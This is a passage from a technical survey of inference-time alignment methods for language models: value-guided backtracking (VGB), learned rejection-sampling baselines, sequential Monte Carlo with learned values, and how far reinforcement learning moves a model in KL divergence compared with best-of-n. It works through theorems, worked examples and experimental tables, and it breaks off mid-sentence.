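In the delayed example, the estimate shows whether the previous token was a good choice. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, uses this information by sometimes erasing a token. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree, with the empty prefix at the root and complete responses at the leaves, and walks on this tree as follows.

1. Start at the empty prefix.
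2. Give each one-token extension a weight equal to the token's base probability times the estimated value of the extended prefix. Give the option of erasing the last token a weight equal to the estimated value of the current prefix.
3. With probability ½, stay in place. Otherwise choose among the options in proportion to their weights.
4. After a fixed number of steps, return the current position if it is a complete response. If not, start again.

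In the delayed example, a move away from a prefix erases its last bit 41% of the time if that bit is 1 and 65% of the time if it is 0.

The walk converges to the right distribution even though the estimates for partial responses are wrong. Each connection between a prefix and its extension has a weight equal to the base probability of the extended prefix times its estimated value. VGB chooses among the connections at its current position with probability proportional to their weights. In the long run, such a walk spends time at each position in proportion to the total weight of that position's connections. A complete response y has only one connection, with weight π_ref(y) · τ(y) if the system uses the true weight τ at the end, so complete responses appear in the target's proportions.

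The estimates do affect how long the walk takes to converge. If they are all within a factor of 1 + ε, then

H² · (1+ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

steps, up to logarithmic factors, bring the distribution over complete responses within total variation δ of the target. A constant-factor error thus costs time but no accuracy. With perfect estimates, the two directions are equally likely at every intermediate prefix, and a walk without a preferred direction takes about H² moves to cover a distance of H. The walk ends at a complete response only about one time in H, so restarts raise the total to about H³ steps. Making the walk stay longer at complete responses reduces this to H².

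For 1,000 tokens, H² is a million steps, compared with 1,000 for plain token-level sampling. In the theory, a step can also add a block of tokens instead of one. With 32 blocks, H² is about 1,000, but each step needs more draws because the largest density ratio is higher for a block than for a token.

### Which errors the guarantee tolerates

A learned value function is rarely accurate on every prefix, so Rohatgi and colleagues prove a second theorem that requires accuracy only on average. For prefixes of each length drawn from the target, the ratio of estimated to true value and its inverse must both average at most 1 + ε. The theorem does not require the true final weights. Its guarantee is weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ, a response drawn from the target is at most 48H(1+ε)²/δ times as likely under the target as under VGB. Best-of-n on VGB's outputs, with n of that order, then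 nearly matches the target's success rate on any pass/fail reward. The bound on the number of steps grows as H⁵/δ⁴, which is polynomial but far too large to use for planning.

Ordinary training does not guarantee even this average accuracy. It minimizes the squared error on base-model responses, and a small squared error guarantees almost nothing when the true values are tiny. Suppose only one hidden bit string is acceptable, and the estimates are 0 for the first half of the string and exact afterward. No estimate is off by more than 2^(−H/2), but the algorithm has to search about 2^(H/2) prefixes before it finds an estimate above 0. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that a small average error in the ratios is not enough when averaged over the base model's prefixes instead of the target's.

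In less artificial settings, a bad scorer can make guidance harmful. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a case in which misaligned scores pulled generation toward a wrong answer, and the results were worse than with the base model alone.

A system that needs only one success can backtrack more simply. Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, prove that the fastest method keeps only the best prefix and draws continuations of it until one has a lower expected number of steps to the goal. The method has to know this expected number. They also prove that estimates of it with small relative errors are not enough for an efficient search if an adversary chooses the errors. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, a variant of their method solved 81% of problems with 15,300 tokens on average, compared with 74% and 19,200 tokens for the search method Tree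 of Thoughts. The result for their method is the better of two runs, which favors it.

### Experiments with backtracking

The version of VGB that Rohatgi and colleagues tested stops at the first complete response, which saves time but loses the guarantee of exactness. Two of their tasks come from *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025), which had already found that erasing tokens after a poor score improves accuracy. That method needs hand-set rules for when to erase tokens and how many to erase.

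The first task is to complete strings in the Dyck grammar, which consists of balanced brackets. The researchers trained a small language model on strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square, and then prompted it with a difficult opening of 16 round brackets. The base model completed it correctly 2.8% of the time. They trained value functions on 10,000 of its completions and drew 3,000 completions with each method, without checking them against the grammar. The momentum version of VGB changes direction less often.

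| Method | Steps per completion | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-level sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 at each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 for blocks of 8 tokens | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB's completions were highly accurate and varied, while taking the best candidate at each token kept producing the same few completions. But VGB saves only a little computation over plain rejection sampling. It takes about 420 steps per correct completion, while redrawing from the base model until a bracket checker accepts the completion would take about 610 and sample the target exactly.

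A second test used 12 difficult beginnings and gave the methods the true result at the last position. Depending on the beginning, rejection sampling took 276 to 981 steps on average and VGB took 315 to 508, with VGB faster on 10 of the 12. VGB also placed opening brackets closer to their positions under the target than token-level sampling did, with an average error of 0.25 compared with 0.39. The version of VGB with momentum was the fastest but lost this advantage.

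In the second task, the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. VGB reduced the error in the distribution of list lengths by 24% relative to token-level sampling. The two methods did about equally well on the types of items in the lists and on the share of distinct outputs.

The third task was to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e", which the base model managed in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The researchers trained no value function for this task. Instead, they set the value of a prefix to 0 if it contained an "e", and otherwise to α raised to the number of tokens remaining. For token-level sampling, this is the same as masking for any α. For VGB, α controls how often the walk goes back. For α from 0.1 to 0.5, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from masking, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher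 probability.

Later work extends the walk beyond left-to-right text. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts the method and its analysis to models that fill in a response's positions in any order. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) does the same for continuous outputs such as images. It also notes that scorer errors can slow convergence and that the compute used for scoring can cancel the gains at small budgets.

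### Learnable Chernoff Baselines

Rejection sampling at each step needs a ceiling on the value of the next prefix, but the highest value is usually unknown. The highest possible weight is a safe ceiling, but it wastes draws when no continuation can reach that weight. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, a single step can take up to e^20, or about 485 million, draws. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a second function to predict a suitable ceiling for each partial response.

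Their method first estimates v, the logarithm of the value, from the base model's responses. It then learns a baseline B for each partial response and accepts a proposed next step with probability

min(1, exp(v(next) − B(current))).

Where every continuation is poor, B is low and the sampler quickly accepts one. If v exceeds B, the acceptance probability is capped at 1, so the best continuations appear less often than they should. A setting δ limits how often this can happen. The method is named after the Chernoff bound, which it uses to set a high enough B from the average of exp(λ(v − b)), where b is the learned part of the baseline. Training must proceed one generation step at a time because the partial responses at each step depend on the baselines used in earlier steps.

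Madhow and colleagues prove that the number of draws depends on how much v varies in one step, not on the full range of rewards. If v has fluctuations of size σ with tails no heavier than normal, then, apart from a constant and a training error, the average number of draws per step is at most about

exp(2σ · √log(1/δ)).

With σ = 0.5, this factor is 8.6 at δ = 0.01 and 30 at δ = 0.00001. Each step adds a total variation error of at most about δ times this factor. These errors add up, but δ can be reduced to compensate, since the factor grows slowly as δ shrinks.

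This error is measured against a perfect sampler that uses the same estimated values. Inaccuracies in those values add further error, and the bound on that added error contains a factor of e^(2R/β)/2 for rewards between −R and R. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 240 million, so the bound is useful only if the estimates are extraordinarily accurate.

In a two-dimensional test with a rare rewarded region, sampling took 5.5 draws per step with the learned baselines and 69 with a fixed ceiling. The two output distributions looked the same, but both differed substantially from the true target because of errors in the estimated values.

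Madhow and colleagues then tested LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked positions over 32 steps. They prompted it for a three-sentence story whose sentences start with A, B and C, and gave a third of the reward for each correct initial.

| Method | Perfect stories | Base-model draws per story |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.0% | 32 |
| Best-of-2 | 74.6% | 64 |
| Fixed ceiling, β = 0.3 | 70.6% | 63 |
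| Learned baselines, β = 0.3 | 74.2% | 39 |
| Fixed ceiling, β = 0.1 | 83.2% | 403 |
| Learned baselines, β = 0.1 | 81.8% | 51 |

The learned baselines reached about the same rewards as the fixed ceiling with 25% to 87% fewer draws, and the reduction was largest for the strongest tilt. However, the task is easy, and a program can check the initials. Redrawing complete stories until one is perfect would take about 62 draws without any training. Getting a perfect story with the learned baselines would take about 52 draws at β = 0.3 and 62 at β = 0.1.

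## Resampling partial responses with sequential Monte Carlo

Token-level sampling builds one response from left to right, so an early mistake stays in it. VGB repairs mistakes by erasing tokens, but it works one step at a time. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) extends many partial responses in parallel and, after each step, copies the promising ones and drops others. Statisticians and engineers have long used SMC, also called particle filtering, for problems such as locating a robot.

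### One round with four partial responses

An SMC system keeps N partial responses and repeats three operations until they are complete.

1. Extend each partial response by one step, drawn from the base model. A step can be a single token or a block of tokens.
2. Give each one a weight equal to its estimated value after the step divided by its estimated value before.
3. Draw N partial responses from this batch with replacement, in proportion to the weights. They start the next round.

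In the last round, the true final weight τ(y) replaces the estimated value, and the system returns one response, chosen with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose the value is the estimated chance that a response will end up correct, and N is 4.

| Partial response | Value before | Value after | Weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
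| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A typical result is two copies of A, one of C and one of either B or D. D gets a smaller weight than C, although D's value is still twice as high. D already received extra copies in previous rounds because of its earlier value of 0.40, and the new weight partly offsets that advantage.

Resampling adds randomness, so many versions of SMC resample only when the weights have become uneven. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) decide when to resample using the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 4 for four equal weights and 2.9 for the weights in the table. With a threshold of 2, the system would keep all four partial responses and carry their weights into the next round. If it never resamples before the end, the intermediate values cancel out and SMC becomes soft best-of-n.

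With resampling, the selection limit applies to each round separately, as it does when a system chooses token by token. In the earlier example, only a string of 30 ones is acceptable. If the values are exact, any partial response that ends in a 0 gets weight 0, and resampling replaces it with a copy of one that ends in a 1. About half of the partial responses are replaced in each round, and a run fails only if all N end in a 0 in the same round. With N = 10 this happens in 3% of runs, so 300 token draws are usually enough to produce the acceptable string, which would otherwise take about a billion complete responses.

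### Where the values come from

The best estimate is the true value function V, which the SMC literature calls the optimal twist. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that V is generally intractable, so practitioners design an approximation by hand or learn one.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues introduced learned values for SMC on language models in 2024, calling the method twisted SMC. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) summarizes how the values are trained. For each length, multiplying the base model's probability of each prefix by the prefix's learned value and renormalizing gives a distribution over prefixes. Training minimizes the KL divergence of the target's prefix distribution from this one, summed over all lengths. This requires prefixes sampled from the target, which importance sampling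 or SMC itself provides approximately.

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires no training. It estimates a prefix's value by sampling several continuations from the model and averaging the resulting weights. Because these extra continuations take a lot of compute, the method uses them only on low-scoring duplicates after resampling, to decide whether to replace a copy with a partly rewritten version. With Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 87.8% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark.

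### How many partial responses are enough

In March 2026, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, proved that the total variation error of SMC is at most

√(H² · C_act · (C_χ² + 1) / N).

H is the number of steps. C_act is the largest density ratio between target and base model for a single step, which is C_tok from the previous section when a step is one token. C_χ² measures the error of the estimated values V̂. For each prefix length, the estimates define a distribution over prefixes, and C_χ² is an upper limit on the chi-squared divergence of the target's prefixes from it (in the convention C_avg − 1). This divergence has a simple form:

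1 + χ² = E_{π\*}[V̂/V] · E_{π\*}[V/V̂].

If every estimate is ten times too high, the product is 10 · 0.1 = 1 and N doesn't have to increase, because only comparisons between prefixes of the same length matter. If the estimates are ten times too high on half of the target's prefixes and correct on the rest, the product is 5.5 · 0.55, or about 3, and N has to be about three times as large.

Take the delayed example from the previous section, in which each 1 multiplies the weight of a random bit string by e and each estimate arrives one bit late. Here C_act is 1.46 and C_χ² is 0.21. For 1,000 bits and an error of 10%,

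N = 1,000² · 1.46 · 1.21 / 0.1² ≈ 177 million.

Each of these partial responses has 1,000 bits, so the number is far from practical. But the target is 111 nats from the base model, and exp(111) is about 10⁴⁸. Doubling the length multiplies N by four but squares exp(KL). Token-level sampling fails on this target at any budget.

The proof relies on an estimate of Z that every run produces as a by-product. This estimate, Ẑ, is the product of the average weights from all rounds and the estimated value of the empty prefix. Its average over runs is exactly Z, which is also why SMC can estimate the probabilities of rare events. If each run's response were weighted by its Ẑ, the responses would follow the target exactly. An ordinary run returns its response without this weighting, and the resulting error is at most half the average relative deviation of Ẑ from Z. Each step adds at most √(C_act ·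 (C_χ² + 1)/N) to that deviation. The proof therefore gives half the stated bound, which lowers the N needed in the example to 44 million.

This explanation also suggests a correction, which is to keep a run's output with probability proportional to Ẑ and otherwise start again. Golowich and colleagues show that if every estimate is within a factor κ of the true value, an error of δ then takes a number of partial responses of order

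H · κ⁴ · C_act² · log(κH/δ),

with about κ² · log(1/δ) restarts. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% now adds a little to N instead of multiplying it by a hundred. For fixed κ and C_act, the total work grows roughly as H², as with VGB, but SMC can do it in H parallel rounds per run.

### An error that remains with perfect values

When the values are perfect, token-level sampling is exact but plain SMC is not, and Golowich and colleagues prove that on some problems plain SMC needs on the order of √H partial responses to get close to the target.

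Their example again uses random bits, but each 1 now doubles the weight of a response, so each bit of the target is 1 with probability 2/3. In each round, SMC divides the weights by their total. A batch with many 1s has a large total, so each 1 in it gets a smaller share. As a result, the probability of a 1 is about 0.15/N below 2/3. This deviation is the same at every bit and becomes easier to detect as the string gets longer.

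| N | Chance of a 1 (target 66.67%) | Error at 1,000 bits | Error at 100,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1% | 39% | practically 100% |
| 100 | 66.5% | 4% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 66.65% | 0.4% | 4% |

A string 100 times as long takes 10 times as many partial responses for the same error. The general bound is loose in this example, since it would require about 830 million partial responses for an error of 4% at 1,000 bits, and 100 are enough.

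A variant called SMC with rejection sampling removes this error. To fill each place in the next batch, it picks a current partial response at random, draws an extension from the base model and accepts it with probability

V̂(extended prefix) / (η · V̂(current prefix)),

repeating until it has N acceptances. The constant η has to be at least the largest ratio of the two values. An extension's chance of acceptance no longer depends on the rest of the batch. The error is at most 1/√N times the sum over steps of √χ², which is zero for perfect values even with N = 1, when the method is just token-level rejection sampling. The price is up to about η draws for each place instead of one.

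### Methods that cannot look ahead

Both versions use only the estimates for prefixes up to the current length to choose which partial responses to keep. Golowich and colleagues prove that any method with this restriction needs more partial responses as the length H grows. The number needed is at least about log H/(4 log log H), even if C_act is 2 and every estimate is within a factor of e³ (about 20) of the true value.

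The construction delays the estimates, so a method with a single partial response has to guess each bit before the estimates reveal it and does no better than chance. To defeat a method with two partial responses, the estimates reveal the first bit of a block only when the block ends, and the problem that defeats one partial response is placed in between. If the method gives both partial responses the same first bit, that bit is wrong half the time. If it tries both bits, each guess has only one partial response to get through the problem inside the block. Repeating this construction defeats methods with three partial responses, then four, and so on.

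At realistic lengths, this bound is too weak to matter in practice. The formula gives 1.3 partial responses at a million steps, and the construction against three partial responses is already 531,441 steps long. SMC's guarantees require N to grow at least in proportion to H, so the number of partial responses proven necessary is far below the number proven sufficient. The bound does not cover methods that sample continuations before deciding, as Markovic-Voronov and colleagues do, but sampling those continuations takes additional compute.

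### A hidden path that takes exponential time

All of this assumes that the estimates contain useful information about partial responses. Zhu and Lu's February 2026 paper examines what happens when they don't. In their model, a sampler can draw a next token after any prefix and evaluate the estimated value of a prefix. It can return a response only if it has visited every prefix of that response, so it can't simply guess one.

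Suppose the only guarantee is that the estimated value changes by at most a factor of L in one step. Zhu and Lu prove that, for responses of T steps, any sampler with total variation error at most 1/3 on every such problem needs time of order L^(2T/3).

The proof uses a base model that chooses uniformly among L tokens at each step, and a secret prefix that covers the first two thirds of the response. All prefixes up to that length have the same estimated value. After that, the value is multiplied by L at every step if the response began with the secret prefix, and divided by L if it did not. This difference in final weight offsets the secret prefix's rarity, so the target gives slightly more than half its probability to responses that begin with it. A sampler with an error of at most 1/3 must therefore return such a response more than a sixth of the time. Since the equal estimates don't help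 it locate the secret prefix, a sampler that visits Q prefixes of that length finds it with probability at most Q/L^(2T/3), so Q must be at least L^(2T/3)/6.

With L = 2 and T = 30, this is about 175,000 prefixes. Rejection sampling of complete responses takes about 524,000 draws on the same problem, so even the best guided method can save little.

### One-step errors

Zhu and Lu measure the quality of the estimates by their Bellman error, which compares each prefix's estimated value with the average estimated value of its extensions under the base model. If the two always agree within a factor of 1 + ε, the Bellman error is at most ε. The error is zero for the consistent estimates described in the previous section. Replacing L with 1 + ε in the hidden-path argument gives a lower bound of order (1+ε)^(2T/3).

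The published proof of this second bound needs two repairs. It uses a vocabulary of 1 + ε tokens, which is not a whole number when ε is below 1, but two tokens and a shorter secret prefix give the same result. The formal definition also gives the sampler the complete table of estimates, so it could read the secret prefix from the table. The bounds in both theorems therefore hold only if evaluating each estimate counts toward the sampler's time.

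In the other direction, Zhu and Lu prove that SMC reaches a total variation error of δ with

N = L⁶ · T · (1+ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

partial responses. The table compares the exponential factors in the two results for T = 1,000.

| Bellman error ε | Lower bound, (1+ε)^(2T/3) | Factor in the SMC bound, (1+ε)^(6(T−1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁴⁸ |
| 0.01 | 760 | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.001 | 1.9 | 400 |

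When ε is 1/T, as in the last row, the first factor stays below 2 and the second below 404 at any length. The total time is then polynomial, of order L⁶ · T²/δ. At ε = 0.01, the gap between the two results is so wide that the cost remains largely undetermined.

For the bits that double the weight, where the values are perfect and L is 1.5, this formula gives about 140,000 partial responses for an error of 4% at 1,000 bits. That is much closer to the true figure of 100 than the bound of Golowich and colleagues is. But assuming a finite L excludes problems with dead ends, because a prefix that can no longer satisfy a hard constraint has value 0, and the drop from a positive value to 0 exceeds any finite factor.

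Token-level sampling is also accurate when Bellman errors are small. Zhu and Lu show that its total variation error is at most 2Tε, so ε = 1/(20T) guarantees an error of at most 10% with only one partial response. When ε is this small, a small SMC batch may do worse than a single guided response.

### When resampling escapes exponential cost

Zhu and Lu conclude that avoiding exponential cost requires a small Bellman error. This holds in the worst case over all problems with a given Bellman error, but a particular problem can have a large Bellman error and still be easy. In the delayed example, ε is 0.86 at every length, but N grows only as H².

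The estimates stay within a constant factor of the true values in the delayed example but not on the hidden path, where the errors of single steps are all in the same direction and compound. With Bellman error ε, the estimate for the secret prefix can be too low by a factor of (1+ε)^(T/3). If ε is at most 1/T, the errors can compound to a factor of at most e, so this condition is sufficient.

Resampling therefore avoids the need for exponentially many samples when the estimates' relative values for prefixes of the same length are correct up to a constant factor, at least on average over the target's prefixes, and no single step has a very large density ratio. The number of samples still grows exponentially with KL divergence, but the exponential applies to each step separately. If the target requires one specific token that the base model writes one time in a million, a divergence of 13.8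 nats, C_act is a million and no resampling schedule helps. If the same divergence is spread evenly over 100 steps, each step contributes 0.14 nats.

The computation then shifts to obtaining the values, through training or sampled continuations, and both require a lot of it when success is rare. Generating a response still takes a polynomial number of partial responses, with a call to the scorer for each one at every step.

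### Experiments on sampling error

To test their bound on a task with known values, Golowich and colleagues used the small language model Qwen3-0.6B under one prompt as the base model and under another as the target. The value of any prefix is then the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts, which is easy to compute. They measured sampling error by how much the average token log-probabilities of SMC's outputs differed from those of true target samples.

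In one experiment, both prompts asked for the same short story, and the researchers distorted the values toward 50 other styles, such as that of a news article. With 32 partial responses of 64 tokens, the KL divergence between the true and estimated distributions over prefixes had a correlation of 0.81 with the sampling error. In another experiment, which used exact values and varied the target prompt, the error rose with the target's per-token KL divergence from the base model. SMC had lower error than best-of-n and importance sampling in tests with 2 to 128 partial responses.

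These results support the direction of the theorem's prediction but not its numerical bound. The researchers used KL divergence because chi-squared divergence was too noisy to estimate, and they describe C_act as extremely large and essentially impossible to compute. They also report that the chi-squared divergences were much larger than N, so the bound guaranteed nothing in these experiments, although SMC still made good use of the values.

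### Experiments on mathematics

The second set of experiments used Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder contest for high-school students. The base model was a Qwen2.5 model with about one billion parameters, and a process reward model with seven billion parameters supplied the values. SMC kept 32 partial responses, resampled them after blocks of up to 64 tokens on Math500 and 128 on AIME, and returned the response with the highest score. Each block ended at a line break or punctuation mark where possible, because the reward model was unreliable in the middle of a sentence or formula.

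With 100 runs per problem, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of Math500 problems and more accurate on most AIME problems. Earlier work had shown an advantage only on average. The comparison uses the same number of responses for both methods, but not the same compute. A 2,048-token response takes at least 32 calls to the scorer under SMC and one under best-of-n, and Golowich and colleagues identify these calls as the main bottleneck.

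More accurate values did not explain the gains. On ten Math500 problems, the researchers sharpened or softened the scores and compared the chi-squared error with how often a randomly chosen final response was correct. A larger error often went with more correct responses, the opposite of what the theorem suggests. The sample is small, but the likely reason is general. Sharper scores eliminate more wrong partial solutions, along with some correct ones.

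Suppose a problem has two equally common correct solutions, and the scorer assigns 0 to every step of one of them. The chi-squared error is then infinite, and half of the target's probability is missing from the output. Golowich and colleagues also give a version of their bound that uses the coverage tail instead of the chi-squared divergence, but it does not help here, because the missing half still counts as error. Yet if the scorer also rejects every wrong solution, all the answers are correct. The existing bounds concern how closely SMC's output matches the target, but a mathematics benchmark requires only one correct response. Golowich and colleagues therefore call for a theory in which the partial responses need to cover only part of the target.

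## How far reinforcement learning moves a model compared with sampling

The sampling methods above leave the base model unchanged, so they must repeat their sampling and scoring for every response. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model to give high-reward responses in a single draw. Training repeatedly samples responses from the current model, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. The trained model, or policy, is a new distribution over responses, so we can compare its KL divergence from the base model with that of best-of-n.

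### Reward against KL divergence

Gao and colleagues made this comparison in 2022. They trained a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. The reward came from learned reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment, both to label the training data and to measure the true reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in true reward:

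- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- RL: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods. Both curves rise and then fall, peaking at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for RL. The best-of-n curve still fit the data at 10 nats. RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to gain reward and to start losing it again. When the researchers instead compared the methods at equal scores from the learned reward model, the two methods looked much more alike, and RL reached a somewhat higher peak in true reward.

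The chain rule explains how two methods can have similar rewards at very different divergences. It splits a policy's KL divergence from the base model into two parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL between the two distributions of rewards + average KL between responses with equal rewards.

Best-of-n and exponential tilting keep the base model's proportions among responses with equal rewards, so the second term is zero for both. Training can also change wording, length and format in ways that do not affect the reward, which increases the second term. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimize.

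Gao and colleagues found that penalizing KL divergence during training did not help much. It raised the learned reward at a given divergence but not the true reward, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this may depend on the training settings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) agrees that PPO moves the model much further than best-of-n does, but it states that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that 8-billion-parameter models reached the same training reward at a lower divergence with a stronger penalty. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' result for the learned reward but does not show whether the penalty improves the true reward. The paper also shows that one common way of implementing the penalty does not restrain the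 divergence at all.

The RL curve also fits methods other than PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic fit.

A newer result relates the useful amount of KL divergence to the amount of preference data. In a simplified model where the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy within K nats of the base model gains at most

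σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, as in the largest experiment, and p = 1, the bound stops rising at 13.3 nats. Moving further cannot be expected to help, because beyond that point the data contain no information about which responses to favor. The square-root form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, which used best-of-n and tilting but not RL.

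### Matching a trained model's success rate

Suppose a trained policy is 50 nats from the base model. Because choosing among n draws moves the output by at most log n nats, reproducing this policy by selection would take at least e^50 draws, or about 5 × 10²¹. Matching its success rate can take far fewer. If the base model succeeds with probability p and the trained model with probability s, the first term of the chain rule is

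s · log(s/p) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

With p = 1% and s = 100%, this is 4.6 nats, and a system that redraws until a checker accepts needs 100 draws on average. The other 45.4 nats come from differences between the two models' successful responses. An average of 0.007 nats per token, about the divergence between a 56/44 choice and a 50/50 one, adds up to that much over 6,500 tokens.

In experiments, matching an RL-trained model can take few or many samples from the base model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base using RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model was rewarded for correct final answers. They used GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares several responses to the same problem. On 120 problems from the AIME contests of 2022 to 2025, accuracy with one sample rose from 10.3% to 19.8%. The smallest average KL divergence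 compatible with these two figures is only 0.04 nats, and at least one of four base-model samples was correct on 20.8% of problems. On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, however, the trained model answered 84.4% of problems correctly with one sample, while at least one of sixteen base-model samples was correct on only 82.9%. Average accuracy hides the problems that the base model almost never solves. Unlike the trained model, the base model also needs a checker to pick out the correct sample.

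### Measured changes in reasoning models

Recent studies of reasoning models compare the base and trained models token by token, but none of those described here gives a total KL divergence in nats for whole responses. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) examined two RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024. The next-token distribution was almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions after training with SimpleRL, the more tightly constrained method, and at more than 83% after training with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. Where the distributions differed clearly, the trained model's most likely token was usually among the base model's top three.

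The study used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that never exceeds log 2, so it stays finite when sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. The KL divergence becomes infinite if the base model can no longer produce a token that the trained model can. But the Jensen–Shannon values for individual tokens cannot be added up to give the KL divergence of a response.

Reinforcement learning can change few tokens and still produce a large total KL divergence. The Qwen team had the base model write responses but substituted the trained model's tokens at some positions where the two models differed strongly. For SimpleRL, replacing 38 tokens per response raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to 25%, about the trained model's level. For DAPO, replacing 280 tokens raised it from 8% to 44%. The KL contribution of each replaced token is unknown, but if it were half a nat, the totals would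 be 19 and 140 nats. Sampling would need about 180 million draws to match the first total, and no sampling budget could match the second.

The largest changes tend to come early in a response. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with its trained version on six mathematics benchmarks. The divergence between the two models, summed over both directions, was 0.19 to 0.34 nats per token higher before the first complete calculation than during the calculations.

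In some cases the first two tokens account for most of the gain in accuracy. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that RL raised the probability that Olmo-3-7B opens its response with a period, a blank line and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. By the formula above, this shift requires at least 0.7 nats. When they made the base model start every response this way, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL-trained version. Always using this opening moves the model at least 2 nats from its usual behavior, but it requires no extra samples because the system can insert the tokens directly.

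Some other openings produced responses twice as long but lower accuracy than no fixed opening, so response length does not explain this result. The opening seems to work through its association with reasoning texts in the training data. In the Olmo training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts begin with "Okay". When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of the training data, starting responses with "Chicken" raised accuracy from 2.4% to 37.2%.

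On harder problems, later token choices matter more. Zhang and colleagues found that starting with "Alright", the usual first word of their trained model, raised the base model's AIME accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from RL. They also tested a hybrid that uses the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differ, about 4% of positions, and samples from the base model elsewhere. It reached 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model in the same run. Imitating the trained model's habits with fixed rules failed; forcing the word "Wait" after certain formulas cut accuracy to 4.5%. The benefit depends on choosing the right token for the context, and a value function supplies that information in guided sampling.

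### Where training saves draws

Training can take fewer draws than selection because it changes the distribution that later draws come from. Suppose the base model meets a goal with probability e^−20, and there are 20 milestones on the way to it. Of the responses that reach one milestone, 37% also reach the next. One could collect 10,000 responses that reach the first milestone and train the model on them. One could then sample from the new model until 10,000 responses reach the second milestone, train on those, and so on. Each stage takes about 27,000 draws, and all 20 take about 544,000. Filtering the base model's responses takes an average of 485 million draws to get a single success.

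This calculation assumes that each new model reproduces the responses it learned from without losing the variety needed for later stages. It also requires a reward for each milestone. If only the final goal earns a reward, the model has nothing to learn from until the first success, which again takes 485 million draws.

Other prompts can provide the intermediate steps. A method that the model learns on an easy problem may raise its success rate on a harder one from one in a million to one in a thousand, after which the model starts to solve the harder problem during training too. Selection cannot transfer anything between prompts. The training draws are also made only once. If a model takes a million draws to train and replaces best-of-100, the draws it saves exceed the training draws after about 10,000 responses, not counting the computation for the weight updates.

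An imperfect reward model needs new data as the policy's distribution changes, to cover the responses that the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues calculate that updating the reward model in k rounds over a total distance d would add b · d · log k to the true reward. They assume that the constants stay the same in each round and that the distances add up, and they did not test the prediction.

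### Base-model coverage limits exploration

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove that training cannot always avoid the search. They count the responses drawn and the rewards requested separately. Rewards can be scarcer if they come from people or slow proof checkers.

In their model, every response y has a vector φ(y) of d known types of features, and the policies have the form

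π_θ(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(θ · φ(y)/β),

where θ is a vector of learned weights. The algorithm sees a response's features only after drawing it. The goal is to come within ε of the best possible reward minus the KL penalty.

For rewards that vary by at most 1, Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm must either request a reward for at least an eighth as many responses as exist, or make a number of draws of order

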